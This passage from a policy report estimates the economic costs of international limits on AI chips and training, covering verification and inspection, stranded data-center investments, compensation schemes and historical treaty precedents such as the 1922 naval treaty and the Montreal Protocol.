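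Owners would also have to announce every chip transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. If the loss is proportional to the delay, two weeks would cost about $19 million, or 0.2% of the data center's value. Owners could avoid that loss if the notice period ran while the chips were being made, but slow approval would cost more.

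Inspectors would probably be cheap by comparison. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. If a treaty required 20 at each of 1,000 AI sites, at $300,000 a year each including overhead, they would cost $6 billion a year, less than 1% of what companies were spending on AI data centers and chips in 2026. The staffing is a guess, but the total would matter much only if it were many times too low.

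Confidentiality is a harder problem. Before a training run above 10²² operations, a developer must show the technical body all of its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then approve the run in writing. The inspectors may not take any data with them, but they can remember what they read. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks, along with costs to industry and financial markets, but give no dollar figure for them. A leaked method for training frontier models would have little commercial value while the agreement banned such training, but it could become very valuable to a competitor if the agreement collapsed.

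Some monitoring methods would also slow the service. Besides slowing the cables between chips, the technical body could restrict arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. On a GB200 rack that serves 869 users at once, halving memory bandwidth would halve the output. The operator could recover the lost output by serving four times as many users at once, if their caches fit in memory, but each user would get answers at a quarter of the original speed.

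The most expensive provision would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, a site with 100,000 H100e would lose $3.9 billion in rent over a year.

### Putting research chips to work for customers

Halting large training runs would free many chips for inference. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of American AI computing in 2025 was inference. On that assumption, the other half, worth about $110 billion, went to research and training.

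If all those chips switched to serving users, the amount of inference would double. With a price elasticity of 1, the extra service would be worth about $76 billion (ln 2 × 110). But companies had chosen to use the chips for research, so they presumably expected at least $110 billion of value from it. The economy would therefore lose at least $34 billion in the first year. The minimum loss is $55 billion with an elasticity of 0.5 and $19 billion with an elasticity of 2. In later years, companies would buy fewer chips, and the savings would reduce the loss. Some chips would never switch, because the draft permits small training runs and research on specific applications.

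These are minimum losses because they leave out what better models would have done for everyone else. Better software and models account for about two-thirds (a factor of 12 out of 39, on a logarithmic scale) of Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound of about 4 percentage points of American GDP in 2025. A use limit that stopped all of that improvement would put up to 2.7 percentage points at risk, or roughly $800 billion for one year's progress. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because national productivity statistics show little of this gain so far and the draft permits some of the work that makes models cheaper to run.

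People would keep finding new uses for AI models even if the models stopped improving. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project includes the claim that today's capabilities alone would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. This belief is convenient for Kokotajlo, who wants AI development to slow down, but it is reasonable.

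### When training looks like customer service

A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning are ordinary inference. A programming service that fixes a customer's bug runs much the same computation as a developer that trains a model on a thousand similar bugs, until the developer updates the model's parameters.

The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definition doesn't make clear whether generating the model's attempts counts toward the limit. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it about six. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts for each one the model learns from. Generating the attempts then takes 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%. If inspectors counted only the updates, a run officially at the limit of 10²³ operations would use 4.3 × 10²³.

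The obvious fix is to count the attempts as well, but inspectors would first have to tell them apart from customers' requests. The chips generating the attempts need new parameters after each update, so if inspectors could confirm that a chip had run the same declared model all month, they could rule out the usual form of this training. But commercial services also replace their models often, and attempts from a slightly outdated model can still be useful for training.

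Agents that do AI research are harder still, because the chips they run on may never update any parameters. An agent might design an experiment, write the code and analyze the results, and the training could be small enough to need no approval. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment needs another look, since OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

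A rule that covers only training runs would not cover these agents. A rule against using AI for restricted research would cover some of them, but it would also affect a lot of commercial programming. The code that makes a hospital's image classifier train faster may be nearly identical to code that does the same for a general-purpose model. Someone has to look at the customer's request, and perhaps the whole project, to tell them apart.

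Automatic filters could do most of the monitoring, but they could flag many innocent sessions because nearly all requests are innocent. Suppose one coding session in 1,000 involves restricted research, and a filter catches 95% of those sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million sessions, it would flag 950 correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so 91% of the flagged sessions would be innocent. If the service paused each flagged session until a person had reviewed it, many businesses would face delays, and people outside those businesses would read some of their confidential code. AI companies already screen requests for attempts to make biological weapons, but AI research is much harder to separate from ordinary work than weapon-making is.

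### What inspectors could do now, and what would take years

Governments could start by locating and monitoring data centers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding clusters below 100 could be quite difficult. Inspectors and cameras can monitor a declared site from inside with existing technology.

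Methods for checking the computation itself need more development. When inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work, the same model can give slightly different outputs, so researchers have to control or allow for that variation. Monitoring devices built into the chips would make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues expect versions that could withstand a capable government to take two to five years, though less secure ones might be ready within months. Governments might be able to retrofit existing chips in one to two years if they had already located them.

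None of these methods can reveal why a customer wants an answer, so they are much better suited to enforcing a limit on large training runs than a ban on AI-assisted research. Governments would also have to start years before they needed the results. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Plan A limits more than use

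The AI Futures Project published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the American and Chinese governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace nearly all existing ones. The chips then go to data centers that both governments can audit. Companies continue to train models and sell services there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate.

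Plan A is therefore mainly a limit on use, and the blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* also describes it as restricting new training while inference continues. But it limits growth too. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries would hold growth to one doubling a year through tradable computing permits, while a review on LessWrong gives the limit as fourfold growth a year in the production of computing and robots. The doubling seems to refer to the whole economy, which would explain the difference, and neither limit is a fixed cap on chip stocks.

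The plan offers businesses more than the MIRI draft does because models keep improving under it. It also relies on monitoring technology that Astral Codex Ten says is one to two years away. The scenario projects that governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. With a stock of 20 million H100e, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100e, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in four weeks. The scenario's case for accepting this is that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

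Security measures could also conflict with commercial use. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. For a 500 GB model to take 20 years, the connection could carry only about 800 bytes a second, or roughly 200 tokens, while a GB200 rack can generate 400,000 tokens a second. Future models may be far larger, which would allow a faster connection, but a site with such strict limits would still be poorly suited to serving millions of customers.

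Companies would also have trouble planning around a limit that changes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the scenario explains how governments would see all computing but not how they would make decisions. A company considering a new data center needs to know when it can sell a better model, and it would learn little from a promise that two rival governments will agree on a date.

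### If monitoring fails

For existing services, an effective use limit is much cheaper than a low stock cap. Inspections and moves might cost billions of dollars a year, while a cap that halved American inference in 2025 would have cost $21 billion at an elasticity of 1, or $54 billion with sellers' markups. For future models, a use limit costs more than a high stock cap, because the MIRI draft would immediately stop most work on improving them, while a high cap would let that work continue for years.

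A use limit also keeps economic losses low only if monitoring is reliable. If inspectors lost track of what the chips were doing, the draft would require owners to switch them off, and users would lose far more than under a cap that halved inference. Governments would face great pressure to leave the chips running and trust each other instead.

A stock cap couldn't enforce the same training limit, because roughly one GB200 rack can complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. It can still limit the total amount of hidden work, including work that inspectors can't tell apart from commerce. With very long inputs and no caching, a GB200 rack generates about 58 tokens a second for each H100e, perhaps enough for one busy agent. At that rate, a country with a million H100e could run about a million agents on AI research, and a country with 10 million could run ten times as many. Caching and better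 software would raise both numbers, so the limit would weaken over time. But it would work even if inspectors didn't know what any of the agents were doing. If negotiators set the ceiling well above commercial demand, users would lose very little until demand caught up.

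## What happens to data centers already built, ordered or financed?

Under a chip cap, the owner of a data center already full of chips could charge more, because computing would be scarce. An owner still waiting for chips would have a building, a cooling system and a power connection, but nothing to sell. That spending would be a stranded investment, which means money put into assets that lose their expected income because a rule or a market changes.

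Which assets lose their value depends on where the cap sits relative to today's stock:

| Cap | Chips already running | Empty or unfinished data centers | Chip orders and factory expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling above today's stock | Gain value once the cap binds | Keep their value if owners can fill them in time | Lose sales after the cap binds |
| A freeze at today's stock | Gain value | Lose most of their value | Lose everything except replacements |
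| A cut below today's stock | Gain value if they stay on, lose it if they don't | Lose nearly all their value | Lose nearly all sales for years |

Under a freeze, a company could still fill a new building with replacements for chips it retires elsewhere. But the old building would then stand empty, so the freeze would strand the worst data centers, which aren't necessarily the newest.

A freeze measured in H100e would also gradually empty some data centers that are full today. A gigawatt site can run about 690,000 H100s. If the owner replaced them with GB200s of the same total computing capacity, the site would need only 577 megawatts, and over 40% of its power supply would have no permitted use. If the freeze instead limited the number of chips, the owner could install 690,000 GB200s, but they would need about 1,440 megawatts, more than the site has.

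### The sums at stake

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) estimates the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. The total may mix different years, because Microsoft's $170 billion covers the twelve months to June 2027, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) (in Chinese).

Plans for 2027 are larger and less certain. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) (in Italian) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion, which would leave them with a negative cash flow of about $163 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (in Russian) reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, up from $88 billion in 2026. UDN puts Alphabet's figure above $300 billion, although the company's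 finance chief promised only a significant increase. If a cap came before companies signed contracts for this work, they could drop most of it without losing much money.

Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have already made large contractual commitments. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 report on these companies by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

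| Obligation | Amount | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt on the balance sheet | Over $800 billion by the end of 2026 | The seven companies |
| Leases that haven't started | About $1 trillion | The seven companies |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $2 trillion | The seven companies |
| Public debt for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion | All borrowers |

The purchase contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the buyer owes the money even if it no longer wants the goods. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) says the seven companies' commitments include energy supplies as well as data centers. The Bank of England counts a slightly different group, which includes SpaceX, and puts its debt and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

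These figures aren't estimates of what a cap would cost. The first and last rows overlap, so adding them would count some debt twice, and private loans make the full total harder to measure. The lease and contract figures are also undiscounted sums of future payments. At a 7% discount rate, $1 trillion of rent paid in equal installments over 15 years is worth about $610 billion today. Much of the money is also for buildings and equipment that don't exist yet. If those were canceled, the seller would lose the sale, but the steel, labor and electricity could be used for something else.

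The borrowing is new. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their investments, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending will exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. A cap imposed in 2027 would hurt many more lenders than one imposed in 2024, which would have hurt mainly shareholders of very profitable companies.

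### A gigawatt site that never gets its chips

Suppose a company is building a one-gigawatt site for $50 billion and plans to spend 70% of that on chips, servers and the network between them. The split is illustrative, but as a rough check, UDN reports that Microsoft recently put about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier.

If a freeze takes effect when the site is complete except for its chips, the company can still sell the electricity and perhaps rent the building for ordinary computing. The resale values below are guesses.

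| Part of the site | Cost | Useful life | Spent before the freeze | Resale value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $35 billion | 5 years | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $11 billion | 20 years | $11 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Power plant and grid connection | $4 billion | 30 years | $4 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $50 billion | | $15 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |

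If the chip contract has a 20% cancellation fee, the company loses another $7 billion. The chip maker receives that money, so it isn't an additional loss to the world, but it matters to the company's lenders.

If the chips had arrived just before the freeze, the site would hold about 1.2 million H100e. If scarcity then added $2 an hour to the price of using each H100e, the owner would earn an extra $21 billion a year. Delivery a few weeks earlier could therefore turn a $9 billion loss into a large profit, and every company with an unfinished site would know this while governments were negotiating.

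By the same calculation, stopping is cheapest before construction. A company that has only bought land and drawn up plans might lose a few hundred million dollars.

### Letting chips wear out

If the chips in the example lose their value evenly over five years, they lose $7 billion a year. The rest of the site loses only about $0.7 billion a year. A treaty that forced the owner to switch everything off on the first day would strand nearly the whole $50 billion. If the treaty instead let the chips run for five years but forbade replacements, the owner would have recovered the cost of the chips, and only about $11.6 billion of value would remain in the building and power supply, some of which would have other uses.

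A government that wants a smaller stock can therefore let chips wear out instead of destroying them. But this works slowly at first because most chips are new. If sales stopped at the end of 2026 and every chip lasted exactly five years, the projected stock of 53 million H100e would shrink like this:

| End of year | Remaining stock (million H100e) | Share of the 2026 stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 100% |
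| 2029 | 46 | 87% |
| 2030 | 33 | 62% |
| 2031 | 0 | 0% |

The stock would barely change for three years and then collapse. Negotiators could smooth the decline by allowing some replacements in 2030 and 2031.

Scarcity would also lead owners to keep chips longer. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more computing with the same space and electricity. An H100 uses about 12 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an owner who could rent it out for $2 an hour would keep it running until it broke. If a treaty were based on five-year chip lives, far more chips than expected could still be running in 2032.

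Data center buildings and power equipment wear out too slowly to be useful for a treaty. Their owners could convert them to other uses, but would probably spend years lobbying for permission to fill them with AI chips.

### Who pays when a lease is worthless?

Many data centers belong to developers that can't borrow cheaply on their own. A developer signs a long lease with a company such as Microsoft, then borrows against the expected rent to pay for construction. The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) compares this arrangement to the financing of Irish apartment buildings.

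If the tenant must pay rent even when it can't legally install chips, its shareholders bear the loss. If the contract lets the tenant leave when the law changes, the developer may default, leaving its lenders with the loss. Those lenders include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, which hold the riskier debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, developers, utilities and related lenders, according to Lichtenberg. Contract terms are mostly private, so governments negotiating a cap couldn't easily tell who would bear the losses.

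Loans secured on chips are less exposed to a freeze. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (in Chinese), reports that chip makers often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips used as collateral. Suppose a maker guarantees that a chip will be worth $16,000 after three years. If the market price is then $10,000, the maker pays the $6,000 difference. Under a freeze, the used chip might sell for $30,000, so the maker would pay nothing. But if a cut bans the chip, nobody will buy it and the maker will owe the full $16,000. A cut would also wipe out the value of the lender's collateral at the same time as it hurt the company behind the guarantee.

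Some of these companies are also investors in their own customers. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 deals since 2023 in which AI firms exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If a cap kept an AI developer from expanding, the developer might be unable to buy the computing it had promised to buy. The supplier would lose a customer, and its shares in that customer would lose value.

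### From losses to lobbying

Pension savers would have a stake in the outcome. Vamvakidis and Wu say that pension funds and insurers have been putting more money into assets that are hard to sell quickly, and some hold private credit. Lobbyists could then present a private lender's loss as a loss for retired teachers, which would sometimes be true.

Electricity customers are easier to identify. Suppose a utility spent the $4 billion on power for the gigawatt site and needs to recover $400 million a year. The site never opens, and the utility can sell the power elsewhere for $300 million a year. If regulators let it charge the remaining $100 million to a million households, each would pay $100 more a year. Those households would blame the treaty, although regulators could have prevented the increase by making the developer guarantee the cost before construction began.

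Local governments would lose the tax revenue they expected from new sites. Loudoun County, Virginia, already gets a large part of its revenue from data centers and would keep most of that revenue under a freeze. A rural county that had borrowed for roads and water pipes to attract its first data center would be the worst affected.

Losses would also reach countries with few AI chips of their own. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, South Korea makes much of their memory, and the Netherlands supplies essential chipmaking machines. If a freeze idled production lines, manufacturers could switch some of them to phones and other products, but at a lower profit. Irish firms help build 70% to 90% of Europe's data centers, and this work supports about 10,000 jobs in Ireland, according to a KPMG consultant quoted in The Irish Times.

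Under a freeze, the five cloud companies that own most of the world's AI chips would collect most of the extra income from scarcity, but they also owe much of the money for buildings that would sit empty. A company with many working chips and few commitments could welcome a freeze, while one that had just begun a huge expansion would fight it.

### Notice, exemptions and buyouts

A long notice period would let companies finish projects already under way and stop signing new contracts. Two years would cover the construction of most gigawatt sites. But if chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock would rise from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 345 million at the end of 2028. A treaty meant to freeze the stock at its 2026 level would therefore freeze it near the 2028 level, even if nobody sped up purchases because of the treaty.

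Data center projects would speed up. If scarcity added $2 an hour to the price of computing on one H100e, the right to run that H100e for five years would be worth almost $88,000, about three times its hardware cost in the gigawatt example. Companies would buy chips they had no immediate use for, and governments might encourage them to do so to get a larger national share.

Grandfathering, which exempts what exists or is already on order, limits losses but invites the same rush. The rules would have to define an order carefully, because if a refundable deposit were enough, companies could order chips they never expected to buy. Negotiators could require proof of large payments and a finished power connection, and choose a cutoff date from before the talks became public. A past date would be unfair to some honest buyers, but any future date would let companies rush to qualify.

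Exempting every signed lease could defeat the cap by itself. A developer that spent $15 billion on a one-gigawatt data center without chips would need about $25 billion in rent over 15 years to earn a 7% return. At that rate, $1 trillion of leases would cover 40 gigawatts, enough for 48 million H100e. The exemption could nearly double the projected stock at the end of 2026. This is a rough upper estimate, since some of the leases are for other computing or include chips in the price.

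Governments could instead buy out the owners. At $9 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $360 billion if all 40 gigawatts of leased sites were complete but empty. A freeze would cost less than that because many of those buildings are still unfinished. A levy of 25 cents an hour on each of the world's 53 million H100e would raise about $116 billion a year if the chips ran constantly, enough to cover the $360 billion in just over three years. The levy would be reasonable because chip owners would be sharing an unearned gain with companies whose chips arrived too late.

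Compensation should cover the money spent, minus what the owner can recover. Companies would prefer to claim the profits they expected, and would calculate them using the high prices the cap created. For the gigawatt site, the owner could claim $21 billion a year on a $15 billion investment. Even a rule based on spending could reward a developer that put up cheap, useless buildings just before the cutoff.

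Conversion is cheaper when there is demand for ordinary computing space. The Irish Times notes that Ireland's 109 data centers mainly provide cloud computing and streaming, and expects that demand to last. But 40 gigawatts is far more than those services could quickly absorb, and many AI sites have dense cooling and power systems that ordinary servers don't need. Conversion also creates a security risk, because a building full of storage servers with a gigawatt of power still connected would be an ideal place to secretly install AI chips.

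### What oil and coal owners got

The best-studied comparison is climate policy. Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues calculated in 2022 that plausible changes in expectations about climate policy could eliminate more than $1 trillion of future oil and gas profits. They traced the ownership of over 43,000 production assets and found that most of the risk fell on private investors in rich countries, including through pension funds. AI investments probably have a similar chain of owners, though nobody has traced it in the same detail.

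Germany has used both negotiated buyouts and auctions to close coal plants. The government agreed to pay two companies €4.35 billion to close their lignite mines and power plants by 2038. For hard coal, it held auctions in which owners bid the payment they would accept to close. The first auction retired 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, including a plant that had been open for only about five years. Owners accepted low payments because many plants were losing money. An auction to retire AI chips during a boom would cost much more, but one for empty data center buildings could work well because their owners would have few better offers.

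Foreign investors can sometimes take a country to arbitration under an investment treaty instead of suing in its courts. Kyla Tienhaara and colleagues estimated in 2022 that oil and gas investors could bring claims worth up to $340 billion against governments that limit production. That figure is the value of projects with treaty protection, so it is an upper limit on claims, not a forecast of awards. After Italy banned drilling near its coast, a tribunal ordered it to pay the British company Rockhopper €190 million, several times what Rockhopper had spent on its project. A review committee annulled the award in 2025.

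Such claims would probably be a smaller problem for a chip cap. American companies have built most of their data centers at home, where they can't use these treaties against their own government. No investment treaty between the United States and China is in force either. Countries such as Malaysia would be more exposed, since foreign companies own much of their capacity. A chip treaty could require its members to waive these claims against each other, but members couldn't cancel the rights of investors from non-member countries.

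The comparison with fossil fuels fails in other ways. A coal plant can run for 40 years, so closing it early loses far more future income than letting a chip wear out. Most estimates of stranded oil assume that falling demand will lower prices. A chip cap would raise prices, so the industry could pay for much of its own compensation.

### Could a crash strand them first?

Market conditions could leave the same data centers empty even without a treaty. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, though they later recovered part of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (in Chinese). The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the IMF sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than expected. Some lenders have become reluctant to finance AI, and Moody's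 has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

This reduces the loss attributable to a treaty. If the gigawatt site had a 30% chance of standing empty anyway, the freeze would add an expected loss of $6.3 billion instead of $9 billion. A cap would also be easier to agree on after a crash, when fewer companies would be building and lenders would already have accepted their losses.

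A market crash leaves assets that others can use. After the dot-com bust, new companies built cloud computing and payment systems on internet infrastructure that earlier investors had paid for. A freeze on chip stocks would stop a new owner from buying an empty AI data center cheaply and filling it with chips. Users would therefore lose more under a freeze than in a crash, even if the original investors lost the same amount.

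Announcing a cap could also cause the crash. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that a sharp reversal in AI investment could lead to "self-reinforcing fire sales," in which investors who borrowed to buy shares have to sell, pushing prices down further. He worries less about direct losses, because debt still finances a limited part of the boom, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that spillovers to other markets were small in the autumn of 2026.

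A fall in share prices after a cap would partly reflect profits that companies no longer expected to earn by serving users, so adding all of it to the cost of lost AI services would count some of the loss twice. The additional harm would come from healthy businesses that couldn't borrow and workers who lost their jobs. A gradual cap with clear rules on compensation would make this harm less likely, but would also give companies more time to fill their empty buildings with chips.

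## When have states accepted costly limits on stocks or production?

No treaty has capped AI chips, but governments have agreed to limit battleships, seal hunting, industrial chemicals, nuclear missiles and greenhouse gases. Several of these limits were expensive. The limits that lasted usually saved participating states money or gave them something specific in return.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships to keep up with each other, and all three were in an economic slump. Britain's economy shrank 9.7% in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan's navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, said he was at his "wit's end." Japan's naval budget had risen from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million, almost a third of the national budget.

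In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries build no large warships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. Five powers signed a treaty three months later. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set ceilings on each navy's total tonnage:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
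|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty classed any warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it weighed more than 10,000 tons or had guns wider than 8 inches. It measured new ships without their fuel because navies had been calculating tonnage in different ways. Owners had six months to strip a condemned ship of its guns and ammunition, and another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

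The cost was large. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reports that Hughes offered to scrap 30 American ships totaling 845,740 tons. He asked Britain to give up 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928 (Harding and Hughes 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The United States had already spent more than $330 million on 15 of the ships it would scrap, which were still unfinished. That was slightly less than 0.5% of annual US output at the time, and the same share today would be about $150 billion. The final treaty reduced the loss by letting the United States finish two battleships and convert two other hulls into carriers.

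Taxpayers had paid for the scrapped ships, but they saved the cost of finishing and running them. US naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923, though part of that drop came from demobilization after World War I.

Japan also won a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, an American fleet crossing the Pacific would then arrive weaker, which made a smaller navy easier for Japan to accept. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a prized new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

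The treaty's main gap was in smaller warships. Hughes had proposed capping the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers at 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, according to the hobbyist site Naval Gazing (2018), and the negotiators dropped the totals. They kept only a limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on each ship, and navies promptly built cruisers of that size. A conference in Geneva failed to set totals in 1927, but another in London did so in 1930.

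Navies also moved into carriers. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) point out in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that navies had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. The treaty therefore encouraged them to build carriers, which would dominate the next war.

Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that Japan wanted to end the "ratio system." Japanese admirals had resented their 60% share from the beginning. Secretary of State Hull (1934) replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, arguing that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal fleets.

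Politicians' economic views had also changed. In the 1920s they thought that cutting spending on warships would restore prosperity, but by the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, they thought that building warships would. They therefore had less reason to want a limit.

### Fur seals, 1911

Fur seals in the North Pacific breed on a few islands, which belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. Hunters on land could pick out young males that the herd could spare, but hunters at sea, mostly Canadian and Japanese, shot whatever seals they saw. They killed many nursing mothers, whose pups then starved, and wounded seals often sank before anyone could collect them.

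Early attempts to stop the hunting of fur seals at sea failed. An arbitration tribunal imposed rules in 1893, but it increased afterwards, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*. In 1897 the United States, Russia and Japan signed a ban that depended on Britain joining, but the ban never took effect. Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, disapproved, according to the University of Oregon's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

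The 1911 convention succeeded by compensating the countries that had to stop hunting. Its text, in NOAA's *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911), banned hunting at sea north of the 30th parallel, except by Indigenous people in canoes without firearms. In return, the United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan gave 10% of its skins to each of the other three countries. If the United States took 20,000 skins in a year, it would give 3,000 each to Canada and Japan and keep 14,000.

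The negotiators also protected Canada and Japan against years when few seals were killed. The United States advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, to be repaid in skins. It promised each at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 if it stopped the hunt to let the herd recover. That clause soon mattered, because in 1912 Congress suspended commercial killing on the American islands for five years.

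Naval patrols could seize ships that broke the ban. Members also refused to import any skin without an official mark showing it came from a legal hunt on land. London was the main market for sealskins, so a poacher would have had trouble selling the catch.

The sealing crews bore most of the cost. Under the convention, payments went to their governments, which each decided whether to compensate the crews. But the herds grew, the American one to well over a million animals, so the countries that owned them could pay the others out of a larger catch. Japan complained that the seals were eating too many fish and gave notice in 1940 that it would withdraw. The convention ended in October 1941, after nearly 30 years, according to the Marine Mammal Commission. The United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union restored the ban on sealing at sea in 1957.

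### Industrial chemicals, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol froze their use at the 1986 level from 1989 and required countries to halve it by 1998. Governments later agreed to phase CFCs out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

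The protocol weighted each gas by how much ozone it destroys, much as measuring chips in H100e weights each one by its computing power. CFC-11 counts as 1 and CFC-113 as 0.8, so a country that gave up a ton of CFC-11 could use 1.25 tons of CFC-113 instead. This let firms give up the uses that were easiest to replace first.

Chemical companies and their customers paid for the change, but the expected benefits were far larger. In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official estimates, which put the cost of compliance for the United States at about $21 billion over several decades and the country's benefits at more than $3.5 trillion, mainly from preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained well over $1 trillion from its own cuts.

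Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and they wanted refrigerators, which used those chemicals. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that covered their added costs. The fund started with up to $240 million for three years and has since received more than $4 billion. China and India joined the protocol only after rich countries had agreed to the fund.

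Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, then exports of CFCs to them, and later imports of their products that contained the gases. Countries outside the treaty therefore couldn't take over the market that members were leaving.

Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs much easier to accept. DuPont, the largest producer, got about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. Some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without CFCs. But many replacements weren't on the market when the treaty was signed in 1987. Its deadlines gave companies a reason to finish developing them, so good substitutes were partly a result of the treaty.

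Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the covered chemicals has fallen by about 99%, but there has been cheating. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2019 scientists traced a rise in CFC-11 emissions largely to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

### Missiles, 1972

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. One froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles and limited the number on submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country's defenses against such missiles to two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site.

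Each government got the other's restraint and a promise not to interfere with the satellites used to verify it, but no payment. The ABM Treaty also let both sides avoid an expensive race to build missile defenses. The United States soon decided that even its permitted site, in North Dakota, wasn't worth running. The site cost about $6 billion and became fully operational on October 1, 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, partly because a large Soviet attack could easily overwhelm 100 interceptors.

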